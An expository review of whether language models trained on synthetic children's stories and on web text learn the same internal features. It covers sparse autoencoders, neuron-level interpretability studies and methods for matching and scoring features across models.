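# Do language models trained on synthetic stories and on web text learn the same features?

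## Story corpora, web corpora and the features models learn from them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Researchers studying how these networks work internally often use very small ones, many of them trained from scratch on only synthetic children's stories. The models in everyday use learned from broad internet text. Whether findings from the small models carry over depends on which features each kind of model learns. A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Some features of a story-trained model may recur in a web-trained model such as GPT-2 or Pythia, while others may exist only because of the training stories.

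A model could learn a feature for the end of a sentence from either stories or web text. It could learn one for HTML markup, the tags in angle brackets that structure a web page, only from web text, where tags appear in source code and programming tutorials. There is some evidence of the sentence-end feature in web-trained models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports directions in web-trained Pythia models that respond only to periods, and others that respond only to newline characters, but it does not compare them with a story-trained model. On the web, a period also appears in decimals, file names and addresses, while in a children's story nearly every period ends a sentence. A direction for the period character and a direction for the end of a sentence would therefore serve a story-trained model about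 equally well, and a researcher who looked only at stories could hardly tell which one the model had learned.

### The story corpora

Models with around 125 million parameters (adjustable weights), such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely produce more than a few words of coherent text. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English was too hard for models of that size or whether the training text was too broad. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Simply asking for such stories produces very similar ones, so they collected about 1,500 basic words and asked in each prompt for a random verb, noun and adjective, along with random story elements such as a dialogue, a plot twist or an unhappy ending. When one prompt asked for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and an unhappy ending, GPT-3.5 wrote a story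 in which the roof falls on a girl's decorations during a storm.

The first version of the corpus holds 2,141,709 stories, which Wu and Papyan (2024) turned into about 470 million training tokens in *Linguistic Collapse*. They counted 29,233 distinct tokens, many more than the 1,500 words on the word list. Some of the extra tokens are capitalised forms and word fragments. Others could appear because the list only determined which words each story had to include and didn't strictly limit the other words.

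Eldan and Li trained models on these stories with roughly 1 million to 35 million parameters and one to eight layers. Each took at most 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor. They also tried deeper models, and had GPT-4 grade story completions out of ten. A twelve-layer model with an internal width of 256 numbers per token scored 8.38 for consistency, against 6.04 for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The test favored the story-trained model, since the task was to complete children's stories. Still, the result gave interpretability researchers a fluent model small enough to study in detail, which they had lacked, and Eldan and Li reported that its neurons were unusually easy to interpret.

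In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories in TinyStories, as well as duplicates, encoding errors and some graphic violence. Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model. Each prompt set a topic, theme, style and narrative device. It also specified the part of speech and initial letter of the first word, to make the stories differ from the start. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5% of the stories. The prompt settings also serve as labels, but some match the stories better than others. When GPT-4o-mini read the finished stories, it recovered the topic 49% of the time and the style only 14.5% of the time, though both rates were above chance. The models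 released with the corpus have 1.25 million to 35 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, compared with 50,257 for the GPT-2 tokenizer.

Even models trained on two different corpora of simple stories differ from each other. Finke and colleagues trained a single-layer model on each corpus, using a kind of layer whose effect can be read directly from the weights, and tabulated how strongly each input token promotes each output token. In both models, many of the largest entries join pieces of a split word. The TinyStories model had far more large entries that link two whole words, and its largest entry links the start of the text to "once". Another 6 to 10% of its largest entries involve stray characters that encoding errors had left in the stories. These entries match known quirks of the corpus so closely that the corpus very probably caused them. But the study trained only one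 model per corpus, so it has no seed baseline (the agreement between two training runs that differ only in random initialisation). Neither model was trained on web text, so the result is only indirect evidence about how stories compare with web text.

### The web corpora

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen compiled OpenWebText in 2019 as an open substitute for GPT-2's unreleased training corpus. RedPajama is a similar reconstruction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA models, and combines web pages with code, books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. *The Pile* (2021) describes the 825 GiB corpus of English text used to train the Pythia models. It draws on 22 sources, and pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up only 18% of it. FineWeb, by contrast, comes entirely from Common Crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) gives its size as 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots,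 and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it at more than 18.5 trillion. The lower figure is about 32,000 times the size of TinyStories.

The variety of text in a corpus matters separately from its size. Wu and Papyan also tried WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles comparable in size to TinyStories but with about 44,000 distinct tokens, and their small models struggled to form coherent sentences. Two small models of the same size, one trained on stories and the other on web text, will therefore differ in competence as well as subject matter, and some differences between their features may arise because the weaker model learned its text less well.

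### Neurons, superposition and dictionaries

All these models are transformers. In a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If h is the vector on entering a layer, then, in the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give (and leaving out a rescaling step),

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

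Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part (MLP) works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of that layer, and projects the result back. Each coordinate of the hidden layer is a neuron. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, it makes sense to inspect neurons individually. No such function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a feature there can lie along any direction.

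Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. For example, a model with only two coordinates can represent three features by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate then changes whenever any of the three features is present. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative ones leaves the right answer. When the first two features occur together, their readings are only 0.5 each. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features are rare and seldom occur together.

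Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to represent several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A neuron that represents several features therefore does not prove that the model had too few neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. An encoder computes the coefficients z, and a decoder adds up the directions:

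z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The columns of the matrix D are the directions. Together they form the dictionary, and one entry of it is a latent, which may or may not correspond to a real feature of the model. There are usually several times as many latents as dimensions in x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it pushes most of them to zero. The columns of D normally have to keep length 1, because otherwise training could shrink every coefficient and lengthen the columns to match, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. Cunningham and colleagues used a leaner version in which D is the transpose of E and c is absent.

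The L1 penalty has a side effect: it also shrinks the coefficients that ought to be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this with a Top-K rule, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − c))

The loss is then only the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ to get the desired number.

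### What it would mean for two models to share features

Universality is the claim that different models learn the same things. In its strong form, models trained in similar ways all arrive at the same features and circuits (a circuit is a group of connected components that carries out one computation). In its weak form, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) drew this distinction in *A Toy Model of Universality* and tested it on small networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two successive reorderings of five objects. The networks consistently turned the inputs into matrices, multiplied the matrices and read off the answer. However, several families of matrices can do this job, and which families a network used varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues took this as strong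 support for the weak form and as evidence against the strong one. Their networks handled algebra and no language, so for story-trained models the result is only a caution that two models can learn different features even from the same data.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) restricts the strong form of the universality hypothesis to models trained on "similar tasks and data distributions". Stories and web pages are not similar distributions, so a story-trained model without an HTML feature is not a counterexample. If the sentence-end feature proved to be the same in both models, that would go beyond what the hypothesis predicts.

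Work with dictionaries mostly concerns the weak form of universality. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explicitly places its measurements in this category, counting two models as similar if their features relate to one another in similar ways, even when the features themselves are not identical. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a narrower test, checking whether individual neurons in separate models activate on the same inputs. Two models could pass the first test and fail the second, because the same feature can be spread over different neurons.

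### Where text enters a comparison

Such a study uses text for three purposes. Researchers train each language model on a model corpus, then train an SAE on the activations the model produces on a dictionary corpus. They run the comparison text through both models to see whether their latents or neurons fire together.

Suppose a dictionary for a Pythia model has a latent for HTML tags, and a researcher finds no counterpart in a second dictionary. The gap may come from the models, the SAEs' training data or the text used for the comparison. If the second dictionary belongs to a story-trained model, and both SAEs trained on the same text with plenty of HTML in it, then training on stories did not produce the feature. If the second dictionary belongs to the same Pythia model but its SAE trained on stories, the model still represents tags, but the SAE didn't learn a latent for them because that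 direction never helped to reconstruct anything. Or both dictionaries may have the latent, but the researcher compares them only on stories. Then neither latent ever fires, so their correlation is undefined and the test cannot match them.

The comparison text can also make different features look the same. If one model has a latent for the period character and the other has a latent for the end of a sentence, the two will almost always fire together on children's stories. On a page full of version numbers and web addresses, the first would often fire without the second, because many of the periods there don't end sentences.

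A fully matched comparison would change only the corpus the models are trained on. Both models would have the same architecture, size, tokenizer, initialisation and number of training tokens, both SAEs would train on the same text with the same settings, and the same comparison text would run through both models. Pairs of published models rarely come close to this. SimpleStories models have their own tokenizer, and Finke and colleagues found that the same architecture, trained on the same stories, scored 26.7 points higher for coherence on a 100-point scale with that tokenizer than with GPT-2's. Model names can also be misleading about size: TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters when its token embeddings are included. Matching one pass through TinyStories would take a web sample of about 470 million tokens, or about 0.003% of FineWeb.

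Researchers must also choose the text on which to train the sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If they use only stories, the SAEs will miss the HTML feature. If they use only web text, the story model's SAE will train entirely on activations from text unlike that model's training data. A mixture gives both SAEs a chance to find the sentence-end and HTML-tag features, but some of it will still be a kind of text that one of the two models never trained on.

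## What inspection of single neurons and features shows

The most direct way to find out what a neuron or latent represents is to run text through the model, list the tokens on which that unit is most active, and look for what they have in common. The list depends on the text chosen. In a set of children's stories, a neuron for HTML tags would still have a list of top tokens, but they would reveal little about its role. Most studies of this kind describe one model at a time. The few that include both a story-trained and a web-trained model use models that also differ in size, architecture or tokenizer, so this evidence bears on the question only indirectly.

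### Story-trained models

In an early study from 2023, Eldan and Li ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through an eight-layer TinyStories model with 1 million parameters and listed the tokens that most activated each of four neurons. In the second-to-last layer, the first neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of their sentence, and the second to verbs for what a character was doing. The first neuron of the layer before that responded to adjectives. Neurons within a layer have no natural order, so picking the first ones is like picking at random. They chose the fourth neuron because it had the highest activation of any neuron on any token. It responded when a story introduced its main character, as in "a girl named Amy".

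Three randomly chosen neurons provide little evidence about a whole model. Even if only half of its neurons had a recognisable role, there would be a one in eight chance that all three did.

For contrast, Eldan and Li showed two neurons from GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, and found no apparent role for either. GPT-2 XL was trained on web text, but it is also about 1,500 times larger than the story model. Eldan and Li had picked the story model's second-to-last layer because most of the processing is complete by then. That reason doesn't apply to the GPT-2 XL neurons, which their text places in layer 12 of 48, although one is labeled layer 13. They also ran GPT-2 XL on the same 20 children's stories, so a neuron for legal language, for example, would have had nothing to respond to. They called their evidence preliminary, and two neurons tested this way show almost nothing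 about the effect of web text.

A larger story-trained model looks less tidy. One SAE for the second layer of a two-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters has 32,768 latents, about 30 of which are active on an average token. Replacing the feed-forward activations with the SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for setting them to zero, so the SAE captures much of what the layer does but far from all of it. Neuron 703 is the largest component of 475 latents, but those latents don't necessarily point almost entirely along it. For most of the latents, the ten largest neurons together make up less than half of the direction's squared length.

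Many of these latents are easy to label. Some respond to "once upon a time" or "the moral of the story", others to verbs ending in -ing or to happy passages before an exclamation mark. The latents closest to neuron 703 are harder to label than those that spread over many neurons. Most of the readable units in this model are therefore not single neurons, even though it was trained on stories.

More recent work has tried to make the neurons themselves readable. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on TinyStories, with an internal width of 256 and 8,192 neurons per layer. A Top-K rule like the one in some SAEs leaves only eight neurons per layer active on each token.

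To measure how readable the neurons were, Korznikov and colleagues drew 100 at random and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from its top examples. GPT-4o-mini then had to use the description to sort 20 new snippets into those that activated the neuron and those that did not. Guessing would get half of them right. The scores were:

| Model, all trained on TinyStories | Snippets sorted correctly |
|---|---|
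| Sparse Transformer | 86.6% |
| Ordinary model with equally many neurons | 66.7% |
| Ordinary model with about the same loss | 60.5% |
| Ordinary model with 256 neurons per layer | 56.5% |

All four models learned from the same stories in the same order, so the difference comes from the architecture. The ordinary models' low scores also weaken the impression from Eldan and Li's examples that training on stories is enough to give a model readable neurons. Evidently it isn't, though part of the gap between the scores and the examples may come from the test. Eldan and Li looked only at the highest activations, while GPT-4o-mini also had to sort snippets with weaker ones, where a neuron's behavior is often less clear.

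Korznikov and colleagues also labelled 20 neurons by hand, four from each layer, again drawn at random, and found a specific label for every one. In the first layer, one neuron responds to "who" just after a character appears, and another to planning verbs such as "brainstorm". A neuron in the third layer responds when characters learn a lesson, usually at the end of a story. In the fourth layer, one responds to "from" in phrases like "tired from playing", and another to the colon or dash just before a surprising object, as in "they saw something beautiful - a rainbow". Neurons in the last layer respond to dizziness, to loud noises and to "from then on".

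An intervention supports one such label. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to give the next word "eat" about 95% of the probability that the full model gives it. One of the 11 is labeled as a neuron for hunger. When Korznikov and colleagues forced its activation strongly negative, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

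The 20 labels cover surface grammar, the states of characters and the conventions of simple stories. Korznikov and colleagues state that world knowledge, abstract reasoning and long-range dependencies are beyond a model of this size. Their sample is too small to establish that, because a type of neuron that made up 5% of the model's 40,960 would be missing from a random sample of 20 more than a third of the time. Other story-trained models also show signs of a little world knowledge. When asked what language people speak in France, Eldan and Li's 8.3-million-parameter model answered French, though their 28-million-parameter model answered English.

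### Single weights in sparse models

A neuron combines many input weights, and each weight can matter in different contexts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested whether a single weight can be described briefly. They used two models trained with about 98 to 99% of their weights forced to zero, one on Python code and one on SimpleStories. For comparison, they included a dense SimpleStories model, trained without this constraint, and the web-trained Pythia-70m.

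They set one weight to zero, found the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write small Python functions that pick out such positions. They then scored each function in two steps. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only where the function applies brings this down to 0.0001, the function has recovered 0.9 of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, the remaining positions account for 0.2. The score is

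score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse) = min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8

A description passes at 0.75 if it applies to no more than half of all positions. To count as robust, it must also hold up across ten samples of new text.

By this measure, 15% of the nonzero weights had a robust description in the Python model, 9.6% in the sparse SimpleStories model, 1.5% in the dense SimpleStories model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. The two SimpleStories models share an architecture and a corpus, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparsity makes weights easier to describe. The gap between the dense SimpleStories model and Pythia is much weaker evidence about the effect of training text. With standard errors of 0.6 and 0.3 percentage points, it could easily be chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each model on text like its own training data, and a short description is probably less likely to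 stay accurate across the varied text of The Pile than across simple stories.

The study's examples reflect the training text. One neuron in the sparse SimpleStories model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six respond to such verbs. Others lower its activation on verbs like "thought" and "believed", or affect it at commas and periods. The Python model has weights for the keywords "import" and "from", and neurons for digits and for quotation marks that delimit strings. This model was trained on code rather than on stories or general web text. Web corpora also contain code, so a web-trained model could learn the same features, but the study doesn't test this.

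The method also favors simple features. Its functions can use only a few neighboring tokens, so they cannot express that a character is sad or that a phrase refers to a person. The method would count a weight for such a feature as uninterpretable.

### Web-trained models

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known inventory of features from a web-trained model. The researchers trained a one-layer model with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens of The Pile. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from this layer, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 in detail. A summary of the paper lists separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text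 and HTTP requests, which the neuron had mixed with other material.

This model is a better comparison for story-trained models than GPT-2 XL because it is also small, so size can't explain why its dictionary has features for Hebrew and DNA. The obvious explanation is the training text, since stories in simple English contain hardly any of either. The model was also trained on 100 billion tokens, about 20 times as many as the Sparse Transformer, but more training on TinyStories would not supply examples of Hebrew.

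Before they turned to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues had tried to get clean neurons by making activations sparse during training, even to the point where only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still responded to several unrelated things. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which fixes the next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain after A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is

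¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, so training favors it.

The Sparse Transformer has sparse activations, yet its neurons score well, which seems to conflict with this result. The corpus may be part of the explanation. The stories keep returning to the same few situations, and 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough for most of the useful features to have their own. Web text has many more features, so the same design might produce mixed neurons again. Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 of their models on TinyStories, so their results can't separate the effect of the design from that of the stories. Training the same design on web text would test this with fairly little compute.

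A different line of work looks for neurons that recur when only the random initialisation changes. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares five versions of GPT-2 that differ in this way, using 100 million tokens from The Pile. For each neuron i in one model, Gurnee and his co-authors found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation arises by chance, so they also correlated neuron i with random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtracted the best result. Averaged over the other models m, the excess correlation is

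excess(i) = mean over m of [best correlation with a neuron in m − best correlation with a random mixture in m]

They called a neuron universal if the average for its best matches was more than 0.5 above the figure for random mixtures. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 passes if random mixtures reach 0.2, but fails if they reach 0.4, because then much of the agreement doesn't depend on any particular neuron. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is arbitrary.

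In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160m. These neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to one specific thing. They fell into a few families. Some respond to a single letter and to words that begin with it, some to the token after a comma, and some to a token's position in the text. One responds to medical text such as research abstracts. The neurons' output weights revealed further types, including neurons that raise or lower the probability of second-person pronouns and one that makes years between 1700 and 2050 less likely. A few neurons change how certain the model is about the next token, whatever that token is.

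A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more common as training went on. Over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them raised the loss significantly, so the models rely on them.

Neither study involved a story-trained model, but the low share of universal neurons affects how to interpret any comparison with one. Gurnee and his co-authors kept the architecture and training data the same across models because this should produce the most agreement. If at least 95% of neurons have no close counterpart even then, finding a neuron in a TinyStories model with no counterpart in GPT-2 isn't evidence that training on stories caused the difference. GPT-2 may represent the same feature with a combination of neurons.

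### Feature types reported so far

The units that studies have described in both kinds of model mostly concern punctuation, pronouns and speech. The units in these rows have similar descriptions, but nobody has matched them to each other.

| Reported in | Feature type | Story-trained models | Web-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Commas | Korznikov and colleagues: the comma after a character's speech or action | *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*: the token after a comma |
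| Both | Periods | Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim: weights that matter at periods and commas between clauses | Cunningham and colleagues: directions for periods |
| Both | Pronouns | Eldan and Li: pronouns that are the subject of a sentence | *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*: making second-person pronouns more or less likely |
| Both | Speech | Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim: verbs of speech | Bricken and colleagues: English dialogue, in a neuron that also responds to other text |
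| Story-trained only | Adjectives | Eldan and Li | |
| Story-trained only | First appearance of the main character | Eldan and Li | |
| Story-trained only | A lesson learned | Korznikov and colleagues | |
| Story-trained only | "From then on" | Korznikov and colleagues | |
| Story-trained only | Colon or dash before a surprise | Korznikov and colleagues | |
| Web-trained only | Hebrew, DNA, legal language, HTTP requests | | *Towards Monosemanticity* |
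| Web-trained only | Medical text | | *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* |
| Web-trained only | Years from 1700 to 2050 | | *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* |
| Web-trained only | Single letters | | *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* |
| Web-trained only | Token position and certainty about the next token | | *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* |

The rows that include both kinds of model probably overstate the agreement between them. The comma neuron in the Sparse Transformer responds to the comma itself, and only at certain points in a story, whereas the one in GPT-2 responds to whatever token follows a comma, in any kind of text. The pronoun row pairs a neuron that responds to pronouns already in the text with neurons that affect whether a pronoun comes next.

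The other two groups probably overstate the differences. It would be surprising if GPT-2 had no feature for adjectives, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* cites earlier work that found neurons for grammatical properties in language models. A story-trained model also has to be more certain about some next tokens than others, so neurons that adjust certainty would be as useful to it as to GPT-2. In these studies, nobody has looked for such neurons in a story-trained model. The rows for Hebrew and DNA are much more likely to reflect a real difference, because a story-trained model has practically no examples of either to learn from. The lesson at the end of a story is harder to judge. Children's stories are a tiny part of web text, and a small web-trained model may not have a separate feature for something so rare.

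### Why a feature can be missing from a report

Researchers publish only a small part of what they find, and they select it in different ways. Eldan and Li showed four neurons, and Korznikov and colleagues described 20. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* groups neurons into families by what they respond to, but these families come from the few percent of neurons that recur across five models trained from different seeds. A neuron that responds reliably to fairy tales in only one of the models would be left out. Summaries of a dictionary also tend to mention its most striking features, such as one for DNA rather than one for adjectives. Bricken and colleagues published top examples for every latent in 90 dictionaries, so a reader could search these for story features that the text doesn't mention.

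A model can have a feature that is hard to find in its neurons because it has too few of them. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of the Sparse Transformer, which has 8,192. The smaller layer reproduced the outputs closely, but about 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of the activity of each neuron in the copy. One neuron in the copy combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Reading only its top tokens would probably reveal no clear role, although the copy computes nearly the same function as a layer with readable neurons. A similar difference between a story-trained and a web-trained model could come entirely from how many neurons each has for the features it needs.

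Differences in depth also make features hard to compare. The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues can't have a feature that takes several layers to compute, such as one that depends on an earlier layer's representation of who is speaking. In models with more layers, different layers have different kinds of features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that a neuron's closest match in another model tended to be at a similar depth. Comparing the second-to-last layer of one model with an early layer of another, as Eldan and Li did, would therefore show differences even if both models had learned from the same text.

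Reading top examples is thus a good way to show that a model has a feature, but a poor way to show that it lacks one. To check whether GPT-2 has a feature for lessons learned, a researcher would have to run stories that end with a lesson through it, search all its layers, and allow for features spread over many neurons. The researcher would also need a rule for how closely a candidate must match the neuron in the story-trained model.

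## How features from two models are matched and scored

Any rule for matching units between two models must specify how to score a pair of units, how to choose each unit's partner and how high a score counts as a match. Depending on these choices, the same two dictionaries can look mostly alike or mostly different. The usual methods come from studies that, with few exceptions, compared web-trained models with each other, so their results are only indirect evidence about story-trained models. The same methods can be used to compare a story-trained model with a web-trained one, but the difference between stories and web text makes some of them harder to apply.

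### Pairing units by when they fire

To pair latents from two models, researchers run the same text through both and record how strongly each latent fires on each token. Every latent then has a list of numbers, mostly zeros, with one entry per token. If a(t) and b(t) are the entries for two latents on token t, and ā and b̄ are their averages over all tokens, the correlation between the latents is

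r = Σ (a(t) − ā)(b(t) − b̄) / √( Σ (a(t) − ā)² × Σ (b(t) − b̄)² )

The correlation r is 1 when the activations of the two latents rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Doubling every activation of one latent leaves r unchanged, which is useful because SAEs differ in scale. The same calculation works for neurons.

Tokens on which only one of the two latents fires lower r. Suppose the period latent and the end-of-sentence latent from the earlier example each fire with strength 1 or not at all. If a tenth of the tokens in a sample of stories are periods, and 98% of those periods end a sentence, r is 0.99. On a web page with the same share of periods, but where only half of them end a sentence, r is 0.69.

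In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare Pythia-160m with Mamba-130m, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same corpus. For each Pythia latent, they computed its correlation with every latent in every layer of Mamba over 1 million tokens and kept the highest value. They also ran the comparison from Mamba to Pythia because the result depends on the direction. A Pythia latent's best match in Mamba may correlate better with a different Pythia latent.

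They also noticed that a higher correlation didn't always mean a pair was closer in meaning. Complex features seemed to get lower scores even when the match was good. To allow for this, they found each Pythia latent's best match in a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and subtracted that score from the one for Mamba. The difference estimates how much the change of architecture reduces agreement. A study of training text could do the same with one story-trained model and two web-trained models that differ only in seed.

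### Why directions can't be compared across models

When two SAEs are trained on the activations of the same model, a simpler score that needs no text is the cosine similarity between their latents' decoder directions, which all lie in the same space. The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

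Cosine similarity means very little between separately trained models. If one model has 512 dimensions and the other 768, the dot product is undefined. Even with equal widths, the coordinates don't correspond. Suppose model A represents the end of a sentence along (1, 0) and HTML tags along (0, 1). Model B could represent the same two features along (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which are A's directions rotated by 90 degrees. If B's later layers use the rotated directions, its predictions can be identical to A's. But the cosine similarity is 0 between the two sentence-end directions and 1 between A's HTML direction and B's sentence-end direction.

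Within one model, a common summary is the mean maximum cosine similarity. For each of the n directions dᵢ in one dictionary, it takes the highest cosine similarity with any direction d′ⱼ in the other, and then averages:

MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

This score also depends on the direction of comparison. *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, an MIT study of SAEs for Pythia models, found much lower scores going from a larger dictionary to a smaller one than in the other direction. This is expected if the larger dictionary contains most of the smaller one's features and many more.

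### Best matches and one-to-one matches

Taking the highest value for each latent allows several latents to share a partner. Suppose one dictionary has latents a1, a2 and a3, another has b1, b2 and b3, and their correlations are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| a3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Under best-match pairing, a1 and a2 both have b1 as their partner, and a3 has b3. With a threshold of 0.7, two of these three latents have a match. If the pairing starts from the other dictionary, only b1 has a match.

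One-to-one matching allows each latent only one partner and picks the assignment with the highest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment without trying every possibility, which would be impractical for thousands of latents. This example has only six possible assignments. Pairing a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b3 gives 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. Pairing a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3 gives 0.4 + 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.45, which is the highest total. Only a2 now passes the threshold, so the matching rate is one in three. The assignment separates a1 and b1, the best single pair in the table, because moving a1 to b2 lowers its score by 0.5, while moving a2 there would lower its score by 0.55.

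Which count is better depends on the question. Two latents that correlate at 0.9 and 0.85 with the same third latent must correlate with each other at 0.53 or more, so a1 and a2 are probably two versions of one feature. SAEs can produce such near-duplicates. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) found two separate latents for "United" in one dictionary. Counting both a1 and a2 is reasonable if the question is whether the second model has the first model's features. The one-to-one count is more informative if the question is whether the two dictionaries divide up the activations in the same way.

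One-to-one matching and best-match pairing can agree closely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched SAEs one-to-one and found that best-match pairing gave almost the same share of matched latents. But their SAEs were the same size and trained on the same activations. SAEs from a story-trained and a web-trained model could easily differ in how finely they divide a topic, and then the choice of matching rule would matter more.

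Paulo and Belrose ran the one-to-one matching twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called the rest orphans. Their scores fell into a high cluster and a low cluster, so a threshold between them is less arbitrary than it would be for evenly spread scores. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) also applies a threshold after one-to-one matching and reports the matching rate as a "shared feature ratio".

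Some studies report how often the encoder and decoder runs match a feature to the same partner, without applying a threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this is a weaker result. Both runs can produce the same match because that partner is the best one available, even if the cosine similarities are only moderate.

### Measures for whole activation spaces

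Other measures compare all the activations at once instead of matching individual features. Let X and Y be tables of activations from the two models, with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each dimension, after subtracting each column's average. Each row must refer to the same token in both tables, but the number of columns can differ. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes the three best-known measures of this type.

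Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is high when tokens with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. CKA ignores rotations and a uniform change of scale, so it would give the two models in the rotation example a score of 1. It doesn't ignore stretching along a single direction. If each table has just one column, CKA equals the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 becomes a CKA of 0.49. Scores from different measures therefore can't be compared directly.

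Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most. It then finds the direction in each space whose readings correlate most strongly with each other, then a second such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With correlations ρ₁ to ρₖ,

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k

SVCCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change to the directions it keeps, including stretching. The score also excludes the directions it drops. If only a few tokens in the comparison text belong to HTML tags, a feature for tags adds little variance, and SVCCA may drop it before the comparison.

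Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of rows in each table and compares the order of the two lists:

RSA = rank correlation(distances in X, distances in Y)

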